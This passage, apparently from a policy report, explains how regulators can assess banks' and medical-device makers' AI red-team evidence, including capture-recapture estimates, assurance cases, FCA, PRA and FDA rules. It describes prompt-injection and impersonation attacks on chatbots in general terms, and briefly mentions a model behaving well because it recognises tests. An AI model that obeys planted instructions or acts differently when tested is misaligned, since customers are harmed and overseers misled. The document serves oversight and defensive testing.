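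The supervisor could also ask whether anyone held a conversation with the assistant. Report A's software sent each prompt as a separate conversation, but people in financial trouble rarely put everything into one message. In Report B, a debt adviser posed as a tenant who mentioned her rent arrears early on and asked about her credit card twenty minutes later. The assistant advised her to clear the card first. Any debt adviser would see the danger, because she could lose her home if she fell further behind on the rent. No prompt in Report A could have exposed this failure, which depends on something the customer said much earlier.

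The bank may also have left the grading entirely to another AI model. If 3% of the 4,990 answers that passed were in fact harmful, the true number of failures would be about 160. Even rereading 100 of the passed answers and finding none harmful would not rule this out.

Finally, the supervisor can check what the bank did about the failures. For Report A, the bank may have done nothing because it considered 0.2% low. For Report B, it can produce 11 fixes and 11 retests, and the supervisor should go straight to the three findings that remain open. The launch might reasonably go ahead if they concern clumsy wording, but it should not if one of them lets a caller hear a stranger's balance.

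These answers make Report B the better evidence on debt advice, but not sufficient evidence. Two hundred hours is five people working for a week. The retests support the claim that eleven known weaknesses can no longer be exploited in the ways the testers tried, but the report doesn't show how many weaknesses the testers missed. Report A supports the modest claim that crude one-line requests seldom succeed, and the bank can easily repeat its test whenever the model changes. The two methods also work well together. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI used prompts from human testers as the starting point for automated tests of DALL-E 3, its image generator. The bank could do the same with its 14 findings, so that the next 5,000 prompts include some about rent.

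### Whether the testers reached the real product

Either report could be accurate and still describe a system that no customer will use. A dispute over American election information in autumn 2026 shows how easily questions arise about which system was tested, and how hard they can be to settle from a summary.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services before the midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the nonprofit's founder (Gardner, 2026), reports that 13.9% of the answers to practical voting questions in an October sample stated a fact that was wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude did worst, with one answer in three wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for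 Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic objected to how the testers had accessed Claude. NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, and that according to Anthropic some of its safeguards may therefore have been inactive. A developer interface lets a program send text to a model without going through the company's consumer app, so anything the app adds may be missing. Gardner's announcement names the seven services but not the interfaces, so a reader with only the announcement would have had no reason to raise this objection.

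The nonprofit told NPR that it got comparable results on Claude's web interface. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate, and one in three fairly describes how often voters saw errors. A patient non-specialist can check this by asking the same questions through both routes on the same day and comparing the answers with the official rules.

The company's own earlier test had a different gap, because it did not measure how many answers were right. Anthropic (2026) gave more than 600 election prompts to two earlier models, which searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. The company concluded that users "are consistently routed to up-to-date information", but a model can search and still give the wrong deadline. A careful reader could notice this gap by asking what the testers had counted.

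The stage of development matters as well as the route. Ahmad and colleagues point out that even a pre-release version with all its safeguards may lack the monitoring and enforcement that operate after launch. Only the live product has all of these protections, and by then customers are using it. A developer interface makes it easy to run thousands of prompts, but the consumer product is closer to what people experience.

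The bank's assistant probably reaches the licensed model through the developer interface, so good results for the developer's consumer app may depend on safeguards that the bank does not have. The supervisor can ask for two lists, one for the tested system and one for the system going live, each giving the model version, standing instructions, filters and connected databases. Anyone can spot a difference between the lists, but judging whether it matters may take a specialist. An easier check is to pick fifty prompts from the logs and have somebody type them into the finished product.

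The bank can also show whether its test questions resemble real ones. Gardner's researchers took theirs word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and people may well phrase questions to a chatbot differently. Companies know more than outsiders about what their users ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that about 0.51% of those in the United States were about elections or voting. A bank has years of helpline calls and letters, and a supervisor could read twenty of them alongside twenty test prompts.

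### Estimating what the testers missed

Report B did not establish how many weaknesses its testers missed. Software engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and two of their methods require little more than counting.

One check is to plant flaws and count how many the red team finds. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the idea to Mills, who proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing. In the bank's case, somebody outside the red team might hide ten flaws in a test copy of the assistant. For example, one dummy account could be readable without a login, and one document could contain a hidden instruction. Suppose the testers find eight of the ten, along with 12 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 80% of the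 real flaws. That implies a total of about 15, so about three remain undiscovered. If the testers find only three of the ten planted flaws, the same 12 real flaws imply a total of about 40, with about 28 undiscovered.

The assumption usually fails because planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, and much easier according to Musa, whose objection Briand and colleagues cite. A high score is therefore only mildly reassuring, but a low score is serious because a team that misses easy flaws will probably miss hard ones too. The bank could make its planted flaws more natural by giving a fresh team the version of the assistant from before the 11 fixes. The flaws those fixes removed are real, but they may still be easier to find than most, since somebody has already found them.

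The other method uses two teams that work independently. It comes from biologists who estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of all the flaws there are, its own 10 must be half of the total:

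estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so the estimate is that four remain.

This estimate tends to be too low because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the assistant really has 40 flaws, and five are so obvious that every team finds them. Of the 35 hard ones, the first team finds seven and the second finds five, and by chance one would expect them to share one. The teams then report 12 and 10 flaws with 6 in common, as before, but 24 flaws remain unfound instead of four. The obvious flaws increase the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they were. The same happens when two teams work from the same public list of attacks. If they divide the work instead, so that one tests debt advice and the other tests account security, they will find almost no flaws in common and the estimate will be far too high.

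Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply capture-recapture to software inspection, in which several people search a document for defects before anyone builds on it. Briand and colleagues later tested the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA, using documents with a known number of defects, such as a 17-page specification for a cash machine that contained 29. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, one of the better versions still had a typical error of more than 27%. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had typical errors of between 5% and 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults,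 because software does not fully meet its assumptions.

A rough estimate may still be good enough to decide whether to test again. El Emam and Laitenberger found that, with two inspectors, following the estimate led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is an easy policy to improve on, but it is the right comparison for a supervisor who would otherwise accept a single team's report.

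*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to bug reports from large groups of outside testers, a setting closer to red teaming. In one example, six batches of reports contained twelve different bugs, seven of which had been reported only once, and the estimated total was 24. A large share of bugs found only once suggests that many others remain undiscovered, and a supervisor can look for that pattern without calculating anything.

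However, most of the evidence comes from research. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review of the method's first decade in software inspection, found mainly evaluation studies and called for more experience of applying it. With a chatbot, unlike a 17-page document, it is also hard to tell whether two teams have found the same flaw, which someone has to decide before anyone can count the overlap. One team may have obtained a customer's balance by posing as a bank employee, and the other by posing as the customer's son. Whether those are one flaw or two depends on why the chatbot disclosed the balance, and it takes a specialist to work that out.

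The simplest check is to ask the testers how much they think they found. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) put this question to 30 professional engineers who had just inspected code at Bosch Telecom. The median error in their estimates of total defects was zero, meaning that overestimates and underestimates balanced out, though individual engineers could still be far off. A red team that hopes for another contract from the bank might be less candid than these engineers, who had no client to please. The supervisor should therefore speak to the testers without the bank present, and also ask what they would have tried with another month.

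### Assurance cases

An assurance case shows which document supports which conclusion, which can be unclear even in a complete file. It begins with a claim, breaks the argument for it into steps, and attaches evidence to each step. Engineers have long written assurance cases for railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, usually calling them safety cases.

The bank might claim that an outsider cannot get the assistant to reveal a customer's account data, and argue for it like this:

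1. The bank's own software opens only the account of the customer who has logged in. The evidence is a code review and the red team's logs.
2. The assistant has no other route to customer data. The evidence is a list of every document and database connected to it.
3. Nobody can trick the assistant into switching to another customer's login. The evidence is the developer's published results on prompt injection.

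A lay reader can find two problems here. The list in step 2 dates from March, before the bank connected its complaints archive in June. Step 3 is about the bank's assistant, but its evidence concerns the developer's model. An ordinary file would have contained both problems, but the reader would have had to work out that they affected the claim.

Janssen offers a vocabulary for such steps, also intended for boards, that grades each assumption as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. Step 1 would count as tested. Step 2 looked documented until the complaints archive contradicted it. Step 3 is inferred, because the evidence comes from a similar system and nobody has tested this one directly. If the developer refuses to release its results, the grade is "unknown", which Janssen treats as a finding. The grades are not probabilities, and we don't yet know whether different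 reviewers would assign the same ones.

The main objection to assurance cases is that a well-written one can persuade without being sound. The bank chooses the claim and the steps, and can hire people who write them well. A lay reader can at least see a weak step, but nothing in the document will alert them to a threat that nobody thought of. If fraudsters can plant instructions in the emails that the assistant summarises, and no step mentions emails, the argument will still seem complete.

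An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have caught the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, treated the work largely as paperwork, and left many of the listed hazards unresolved. A careful outsider could have counted the unresolved hazards, but only someone with engineering knowledge could have seen that a fuel pipe ran too close to a source of heat.

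Supervisors can make a misleading case harder to write by requiring the bank to list what would prove the claim false, and by giving the case to a hostile reader to look for missing steps. The case's structure also helps them decide where to use scarce expertise. A supervisor who can borrow an AI specialist for two days could have a colleague check the dates and the database list, and have the specialist spend both days on step 3 and on what the argument leaves out.

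## How financial regulators examine firms' AI testing

British banks have two main supervisors. The FCA looks at how they treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, looks at whether they are financially sound. A bank needs the PRA's permission before it can use its own model to calculate its capital requirements, but it can launch an AI assistant for millions of customers without such permission. A supervisor may read the red-team report months after the launch, or not at all. In most cases, then, the bank's own staff test the assistant and decide before launch whether the testing was adequate, and the supervisor judges how well they made that decision.

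### The duties behind a test

Because the FCA has no AI-specific rules, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, any duty to red-team has to come from broader ones.

One of these is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A red-team report is evidence of what a bank could foresee. Once a tester has recorded that the assistant tells a tenant in arrears to pay off her credit card first, the bank can hardly claim later that the harm was a surprise. Avoiding testing would be a poor defence, because the standard is what a firm could reasonably have foreseen, and any bank can foresee that people will try to trick a chatbot. It is much less clear how thoroughly the bank must test.

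The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes a named executive answerable for each important part of a firm. If the assistant causes the bank to break a rule, the FCA can act against the executive responsible, provided it can show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A thorough red-team report would help the executive's defence, but executives don't know how thorough it has to be. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that a few respondents complained that the vagueness of "reasonable steps" slows decisions because managers fear being held personally liable. Executives have to sign off even though they often have no more AI expertise than the supervisor.

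The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, goes into more detail about testing. It covers banks that have permission to use their own models for capital purposes, which tend to be the larger ones, and sets out five principles:

1. keep an inventory of models and rank them by risk
2. give the board and a named senior manager responsibility for them
3. develop, test and document each model properly
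4. have people who did not build the model validate it
5. limit the damage when a model performs badly, for example by restricting its use

SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to include systems that output text, so a bank could reasonably put its AI assistant in its model inventory. The bank would then rank the assistant by how much depends on it and how complex it is, and a high rank would call for more intensive validation.

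Banks' validation methods were developed for models that make predictions. If a credit model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, validators can wait a year and compare that figure with the actual default rate. An AI assistant makes no prediction of that kind, and its worst failures may depend on attacks that no fraudster has tried yet. Someone who has spent a career checking credit models may not know how to attack a chatbot, so banks as well as regulators may lack the expertise needed. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), on discussions that the Bank of England held with the PRA and FCA in late 2025, reports that cautious risk staff and traditional validation methods were slowing the use of AI, and that there were calls for updated supervisory expectations on testing. The slowness could mean that the methods don't suit the technology, or that the validators found something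 wrong.

### What the bank keeps and when a supervisor asks

FCA rules require a firm to keep orderly records that let the regulator check its compliance. SS1/23 adds a model inventory, documentation that would let a knowledgeable outsider understand how a model works and what its limits are, and a yearly self-assessment that the PRA can ask to see. Neither specifically mentions transcripts of attacks. If a bank kept only its testers' summary, a supervisor would have no transcripts to sample, and recreating them might be impossible once the developer had replaced the model.

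There are several ways for the evidence to reach a regulator:

| Route | What sets it off | Who examines the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A complaint, an incident, or routine supervision | The regulator's own staff |
| Review of many firms | The regulator wants to compare practice across a market | The regulator's own staff |
| Skilled person review | Concern about a particular firm | An outside expert, who reports to the regulator |
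| AI Live Testing | The firm volunteers | FCA staff and a hired technical company |

Firms must also tell their regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear, without being asked. A serious leak of customer data clearly qualifies, but a worrying red-team finding that the firm fixed before launch may not. The largest banks also undergo CBEST, a programme of supervised cyber red teaming, but they have no equivalent timetable for testing chatbots.

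When a supervisor does ask, the firm's conduct after launch matters as much as the original test. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) predicts that enforcement will come from failures to meet existing obligations, such as when a firm does not understand how its models reach decisions or does not monitor their outputs. The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale* reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, also called for continuous checks on live models to detect bias and drift (a gradual change in performance as conditions move away from those in which the firm tested the model).

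The bank could do part of this monitoring by rerunning its red team's 300 account-data attacks every week. If a change to the licensed model let 2% of such attacks through, a single rerun would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one success (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰), assuming independent attempts. If the change let through only one attack in a thousand, the chance would fall to about 26%. The reruns are therefore good at detecting large changes but can easily miss small ones, and they won't detect attacks that nobody has thought of. A supervisor needs no AI knowledge to check that the reruns took place and that somebody read the results.

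The hardest question to settle is how well a model must perform before a firm can use it. The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal for AI Live Testing, 15 of them from regulated firms, and respondents said that deciding when a model is ready can be subjective. They asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or whether it should be 95%, and whether a model that only matches human staff is ready for use. Over 10,000 conversations, the difference between 90% and 95% is 500 wrong answers. Comparing the assistant with staff is a sensible way to judge ordinary mistakes, but it works less well for deliberate attacks. A fraudster who fools one employee has to start again with the next, while a trick that fools the assistant may work on every call until somebody notices.

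Some respondents also told the FCA that without explicit guidelines, firms either choose the more cautious option or leave the decision to an internal committee. Other responses suggested that these committees understand privacy and security better than model accuracy. A supervisor who relies on a committee's approval may therefore be relying on another group of non-specialists.

### Skilled person reviews

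Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator that doubts a bank's testing, or cannot assess it, can require a report from an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person".

The regulator first sends the bank a notice specifying what the report must cover and when it is due. Either the bank proposes an expert for the regulator to approve, or the regulator appoints one, usually from a panel of firms it has already vetted. The bank normally pays in both cases. The expert inspects records, interviews staff and may carry out tests, then reports to the regulator. The bank can usually comment on factual errors in a draft.

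For the debt assistant, the regulator might ask whether the testing covered the product that customers use, whether the testers adapted their attacks to the assistant's replies, and whether the fixes removed the weaknesses or only blocked the original wording of the attacks. An expert with full access to the logs could answer these questions far better than a supervisor with a summary, but someone at the regulator has to think of them first. If the notice requires the expert to report only whether the bank "followed its testing policy", the expert can truthfully say yes even if the policy was inadequate.

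Choosing the expert is similarly difficult. Vetting for the panel helps, but a consultancy can be excellent on governance and have nobody who has got past a language model's safeguards. It may also hope to sell AI advice to other banks. A regulator can ask who will do the work and which comparable systems they have attacked, just as it would ask about relevant experience for a review of anti-money-laundering controls.

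The Act requires anyone who provides services to the firm under review to give the skilled person the assistance that person reasonably requires. As worded, this could cover the developer of a licensed model as well as the bank, which could help when the developer is obstructing the review. The duty would be harder to enforce against a company in California with no British office, and the parties could dispute whether unpublished red-team transcripts are "reasonably" required.

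Reviews are too rare to be the normal way of checking AI tests. The FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms but commissions only dozens of reviews a year, on subjects from client money to financial crime. A large review can cost a firm millions of pounds, which is reasonable if there are serious doubts about a big bank's assistant but excessive for a small lender whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours.

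### Pressure for clearer guidance

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a wait-and-see approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI stress tests to see how firms and markets would cope if widely used systems failed. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers should have about the systems they are responsible for. Deciding how much assurance they should have comes close to deciding how much testing is enough.

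The regulators replied in April, and the FCA promised further guidance but no new rules. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, argues in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation can. This is a fair objection to a detailed rulebook, since a required list of attacks would soon be out of date. The objection is weaker if regulators only specify what a competent test report should contain, because a threat model and a count of attempts will still matter when today's attacks no longer work.

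The FCA had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded in July that the overall framework "remains sound". Respondents wanted to know how to interpret the existing rules and did not ask for different ones. Mills, who describes himself as an "almost former regulator", helped to build the Consumer Duty, so he was assessing a framework he had helped to create. Still, no firm argued for changing the senior managers' accountability system, even though executives have an obvious interest in weakening it.

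The review raises more concerns about individual firms. It finds that AI creates or amplifies risks in governance, outcome testing and accountability, especially where models change quickly and decisions depend on complex supply chains. It expects firms to extend their existing model risk management to cover more complex systems and greater reliance on outside providers. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and the end of the review in July 2026. If the bank's supplier updated its model at even a fraction of that pace, a yearly validation would usually describe a model the bank no longer used.

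Mills sets out five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An adviser who authorises each repayment plan the debt assistant drafts is an approver and can catch a bad plan. If the assistant agrees plans by itself and the adviser watches the monthly figures, the adviser is an observer, and the tenant may have missed her rent before anyone notices. The same red-team result supports a launch far better when the adviser is an approver, so a supervisor should find out which role the testers assumed.

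The FCA published the promised guidance on 19 October 2026 as a web page, *AI in financial services* (2026), and amended it on 1 December. It gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, discussions with industry and the FCA's own testing schemes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep important services running through disruption. Testing and red teaming are not among the three areas but are relevant to all of them. For instance, the rent-arrears failure falls under the first, the decision to launch with three open findings under the second, and an attack that knocks out the helpline under the third.

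The page is meant to help firms apply existing rules and creates no new ones. An example of poor practice counts against a bank only if the bank's conduct also breaches one of those rules. The examples may still have a large practical effect, because a supervisor with no AI background can compare a bank's file with them and ask about the differences. LawFuel expects supervisors to look harder at firms' use of AI and advises firms to compare each of their uses with the examples. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn of enforcement over failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies.

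Others doubt that the page answers firms' questions. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argued a month later that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026). Both reactions are reasonable. Examples help when a bank has plainly done well or badly, but the bank with 300 failed attacks and a clean report is somewhere in between.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme lets it see how a firm tests its AI before anything has gone wrong. The FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025, took applications from July to September and planned to start work with the first firms in October. It planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each.

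The first cohort had seven firms: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The FCA said that many of their AI applications concerned retail finance, including debt resolution, financial advice and complaint handling. It planned to open applications for a second cohort in January 2026 and begin testing in April.

Participants get help from the FCA's regulatory staff and from its technical partner, Advai, a British company that specialises in automated testing and evaluation of AI systems. Advai (2025) says it works with the FCA and the firms over about twelve months to learn how they develop, test and deploy AI, find out which assurance methods work, and help define what "good" looks like in practice. This gives the FCA technical knowledge that its supervisors may lack, and lets them watch specialists and banks debate real systems. However, Advai sells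 AI assurance and is also helping to shape the regulator's idea of good assurance. Its advice may well be right, but the FCA has reason to check it with people who have no commercial interest in the answer.

A significant number of respondents to the proposal wanted the scheme to stress-test models against hostile inputs and cyber threats, and some wanted criminals' use of AI to be a priority. Others wanted the scheme to explore what a bank should do when a supplier will not explain its model. The FCA said its summary of the responses did not set out its own policy.

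Respondents also asked the FCA to keep the scheme separate from ordinary supervision. A bank will show its worst transcripts more readily to people who aren't deciding whether to discipline it. But if the separation keeps what the testing team learns about attacks on debt assistants from reaching the supervisor of a bank outside the scheme, that supervisor is no better equipped than before. Publishing the lessons partly solves this problem. The October page already draws on AI Live Testing, and the FCA committed to publishing an evaluation report when the roughly twelve-month process ends.

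That evaluation would be more useful if it reported how many weaknesses Advai found that the firms had missed, and whether the firms' own reports would have given a supervisor any sign of them, than if it reported only that participants found the scheme helpful. The participants volunteered and the FCA selected them, so their testing is probably better than average. Taking part in the scheme does not certify that a firm's product is safe.

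### When the developer's evidence is missing

A bank that licenses its model from a vendor can hand over every document it has and still leave a supervisor without all the information needed. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted that danger from the October page. SS1/23 asks a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the same standard as the bank's own models, and to validate its own use of the product. The bank can largely validate its own use, but checking the model's validation depends on what the developer will disclose.

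The FCA's consultation drew many complaints about access to suppliers' models. Respondents said suppliers may be unable or unwilling to give details of algorithms, known biases or margins of error, and that large models inside other products change continuously without the user seeing it. They also said the bank bears the regulatory risk if the FCA decides the bank tested too little. According to the consultation summary, some firms currently rely only on models they built themselves. That solves the access problem, but their models may be weaker, and a bank's own developers can also overlook things.

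Gaps in a bank's knowledge of the developer's testing matter more for some claims than for others. The bank can show that an outsider cannot get at a customer's balance by attacking the finished assistant and putting controls in its own software, whatever the developer tested. It cannot easily find out whether the developer's testers discovered an attack and decided not to publish it, whether a recent update brought back an old weakness, or whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. A supervisor should expect the bank to say which parts of its argument depend on these unknowns.

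Contracts can help, because a bank can insist on notice before the model changes, a summary of relevant test results, and the right to attack the service without breaching its terms. NatWest or Santander might get such terms, but a small insurer probably won't. Mills expects AI to make firms significantly dependent on suppliers that hold market power over their core operations. In its submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asks for clarity on how existing duties apply where a technology provider is unregulated. In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This is a start, but the FCA is far less able to enforce its expectations on an unregulated developer than on a bank.

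Clean test reports from different banks are also weaker evidence when the banks depend on the same few models. Suppose twenty banks build assistants on one model and all submit clean results. If the model has a weakness that ordinary testers tend to miss, all twenty teams will probably miss it. Under the correction for correlated attempts that Kaur applies to red teaming, with an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the twenty reports would carry about as much information as two independent ones. Mills warns of the same problem across the market, where a failure in a widely used model could spread rapidly between firms, and recommends AI-enabled supervision partly to spot patterns that no single firm can see.

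Parliament has given regulators one way to oversee suppliers directly. Under the critical third parties regime, whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025, the Treasury can designate a company if the failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA can then set rules for those services, demand information, and require tests and expert reviews. When the Treasury Committee reported a year later, the Treasury had not designated any companies. The committee wanted it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

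Designating a developer would solve only part of the problem. The regime covers resilience, such as whether a provider can withstand a cyberattack, recover from an outage and warn its customers in time. A developer could meet those requirements while its model gave terrible debt advice. Its cyber security duties might produce some evidence about prompt injection, and regulators could question the developer directly instead of going through the banks. But designation would not mean that regulators had approved the model, and the banks would remain fully responsible for their own products. Smaller suppliers would stay outside the regime because their failure would not threaten the financial system. Respondents to the FCA's consultation were worried about the maturity of some of these suppliers. The February summary of the Bank's roundtables mentions a different remedy, minimum standards for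 third-party AI providers, which could cover companies too small to designate. According to RegAlert, the aim was to speed up responsible adoption.

### Singapore and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's whole financial sector, has been more specific. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their use of AI, and would explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The guidelines would also call for controls throughout a system's life, including evaluation and testing, human oversight, monitoring, and management of risks from outside suppliers.

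Much of this resembles SS1/23, but SS1/23 covers models in general and only certain banks. Under the guidelines, a Singaporean supervisor could ask an insurer how it tested its chatbot without first having to argue that the chatbot is a model. The authority's 2024 paper on banks' practices also described "compensatory testing", in which some banks tested a bought model more rigorously themselves because they could not see how the supplier had built or tested it. This works well for weaknesses that show up in the finished product, but it cannot recover what the developer knows and has not disclosed. Singapore does not set a general number of attacks or a pass mark either.

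The United States has moved in the opposite direction from Britain. From 2011, its banking supervisors used guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge" of models by informed people independent enough to be critical. It told banks to expect test results from vendors and, where a vendor kept details secret, to rely more on their own analysis of how the model's outputs responded to different inputs. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI because they consider the technology new and fast-changing. Banks must still manage the risks under their general duty to operate safely, but the current model-risk guidance does not cover a bank's generative AI chatbot. A British examiner can still ask who validated such a chatbot and whether that person could have stopped its launch.

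## How medical device regulators examine AI testing

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices, including software, before anyone can sell them, whereas a bank can launch an AI assistant without first showing its supervisor any test results. FDA reviewers read the test evidence while they can still stop the product, and the company has a strong incentive to answer their questions because it earns nothing from the device until they are satisfied.

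Suppose a company has built an app for people with heart failure. Each morning the app asks about their weight and breathing, and a language model then tells them whether to take an extra water tablet to remove excess fluid. Wrong advice could put somebody in hospital, but whether a regulator examines the app before launch depends on the country and on how the law classifies the app.

### Medical AI that no reviewer sees

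Device law applies to products that their makers intend for a medical purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of the AI used in health care. A general-purpose chatbot can answer the same question about water tablets, but if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, it normally falls outside the definition of a device and the FDA doesn't review its medical answers, even if many patients rely on them.

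Congress has also excluded some software that advises clinicians. The software must meet four criteria, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must work with ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them. A tool that suggests antibiotics to a doctor and shows the guideline behind each suggestion could qualify, but the heart failure app could not because it advises patients.

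In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these criteria, under which it had objected to tools that offer one recommendation instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA will now use its discretion not to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. This is sensible, since adding bad options to a list doesn't help anyone. But it probably means that more AI tools will reach doctors without a reviewer reading a test report.

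Britain has a similar exclusion for software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The trade publication HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports guidance from the MHRA, the medical device regulator, that such software is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A summary that leaves out an allergy could still harm a patient. The MHRA advises users to consider what they need for safe deployment, which leaves a hospital to judge the supplier's testing.

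### A submission to the FDA

The maker of the heart failure app first has to choose an FDA review route. Under the most common one, 510(k), it would argue that the app is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If no such device exists and the risk is low or moderate, it can make a De Novo request. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. The company can ask the FDA to comment on its plans before it files. After it files, the reviewer can put the application on hold and ask for more tests.

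The security part of the file follows FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on 3 February to replace a version from June 2025. The FDA wants a threat model, diagrams of the system and its connections, and the results of several kinds of testing. One diagram, the "multi-patient harm view", should show how the company would prevent or respond to an attack that could injure many patients at once. The report of any penetration test should cover:

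- the testers' independence and technical expertise
- the scope of the testing
- its duration
- the methods
- the results, findings and observations

A reviewer with no AI background could use this list to see, for example, that two of the company's own developers spent three days testing the login page and never tested the language model. The reviewer would find it harder to judge whether three weeks of testing the model would have been enough, because the guidance sets no minimum.

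The FDA also asks for the original report from any outside testers, so the company cannot send only its own summary. The company should explain why it has not fixed each remaining finding. If it plans to fix the problem later, it should say when, and whether devices sold in the meantime will get the update. Such a plan would be very useful to a bank supervisor faced with three open findings.

The guidance is not binding, and in FDA documents "should" means a recommendation. But Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advised companies in June to check their practices against it. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law behind the guidance, requires makers of connected devices to have processes that provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. A company that ignores the guidance has to provide that assurance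 some other way.

The guidance specific to AI has less weight. The FDA issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for Implementation". In early 2026 the final version was still on the FDA's B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda. The draft is mostly about performance. In it, the FDA asks companies to test a model on data kept separate from its development data and to report results for relevant groups of patients. The draft also covers security threats particular to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make a model make mistakes.

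Neither document requires a company to have people try to make a language model give bad answers. The cybersecurity guidance comes closest by recommending tests of "abuse or misuse cases" and unexpected inputs. On that basis, a reviewer could reasonably ask whether an instruction hidden in a pharmacy's message can change the app's advice about tablets.

However, some of the app's worst failures can happen without an attacker. A patient who dreads going back to hospital might tell the app that she feels fine, then mention that she slept in an armchair. A cardiologist would recognise this as a possible sign of fluid on her lungs, but a penetration tester could work on the app for months without thinking to test for it. The FDA employs clinicians who could ask for such a test, but the company has no clear instruction to run it before they ask. At a conference in October, FDA and MHRA officials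 discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

### The British route

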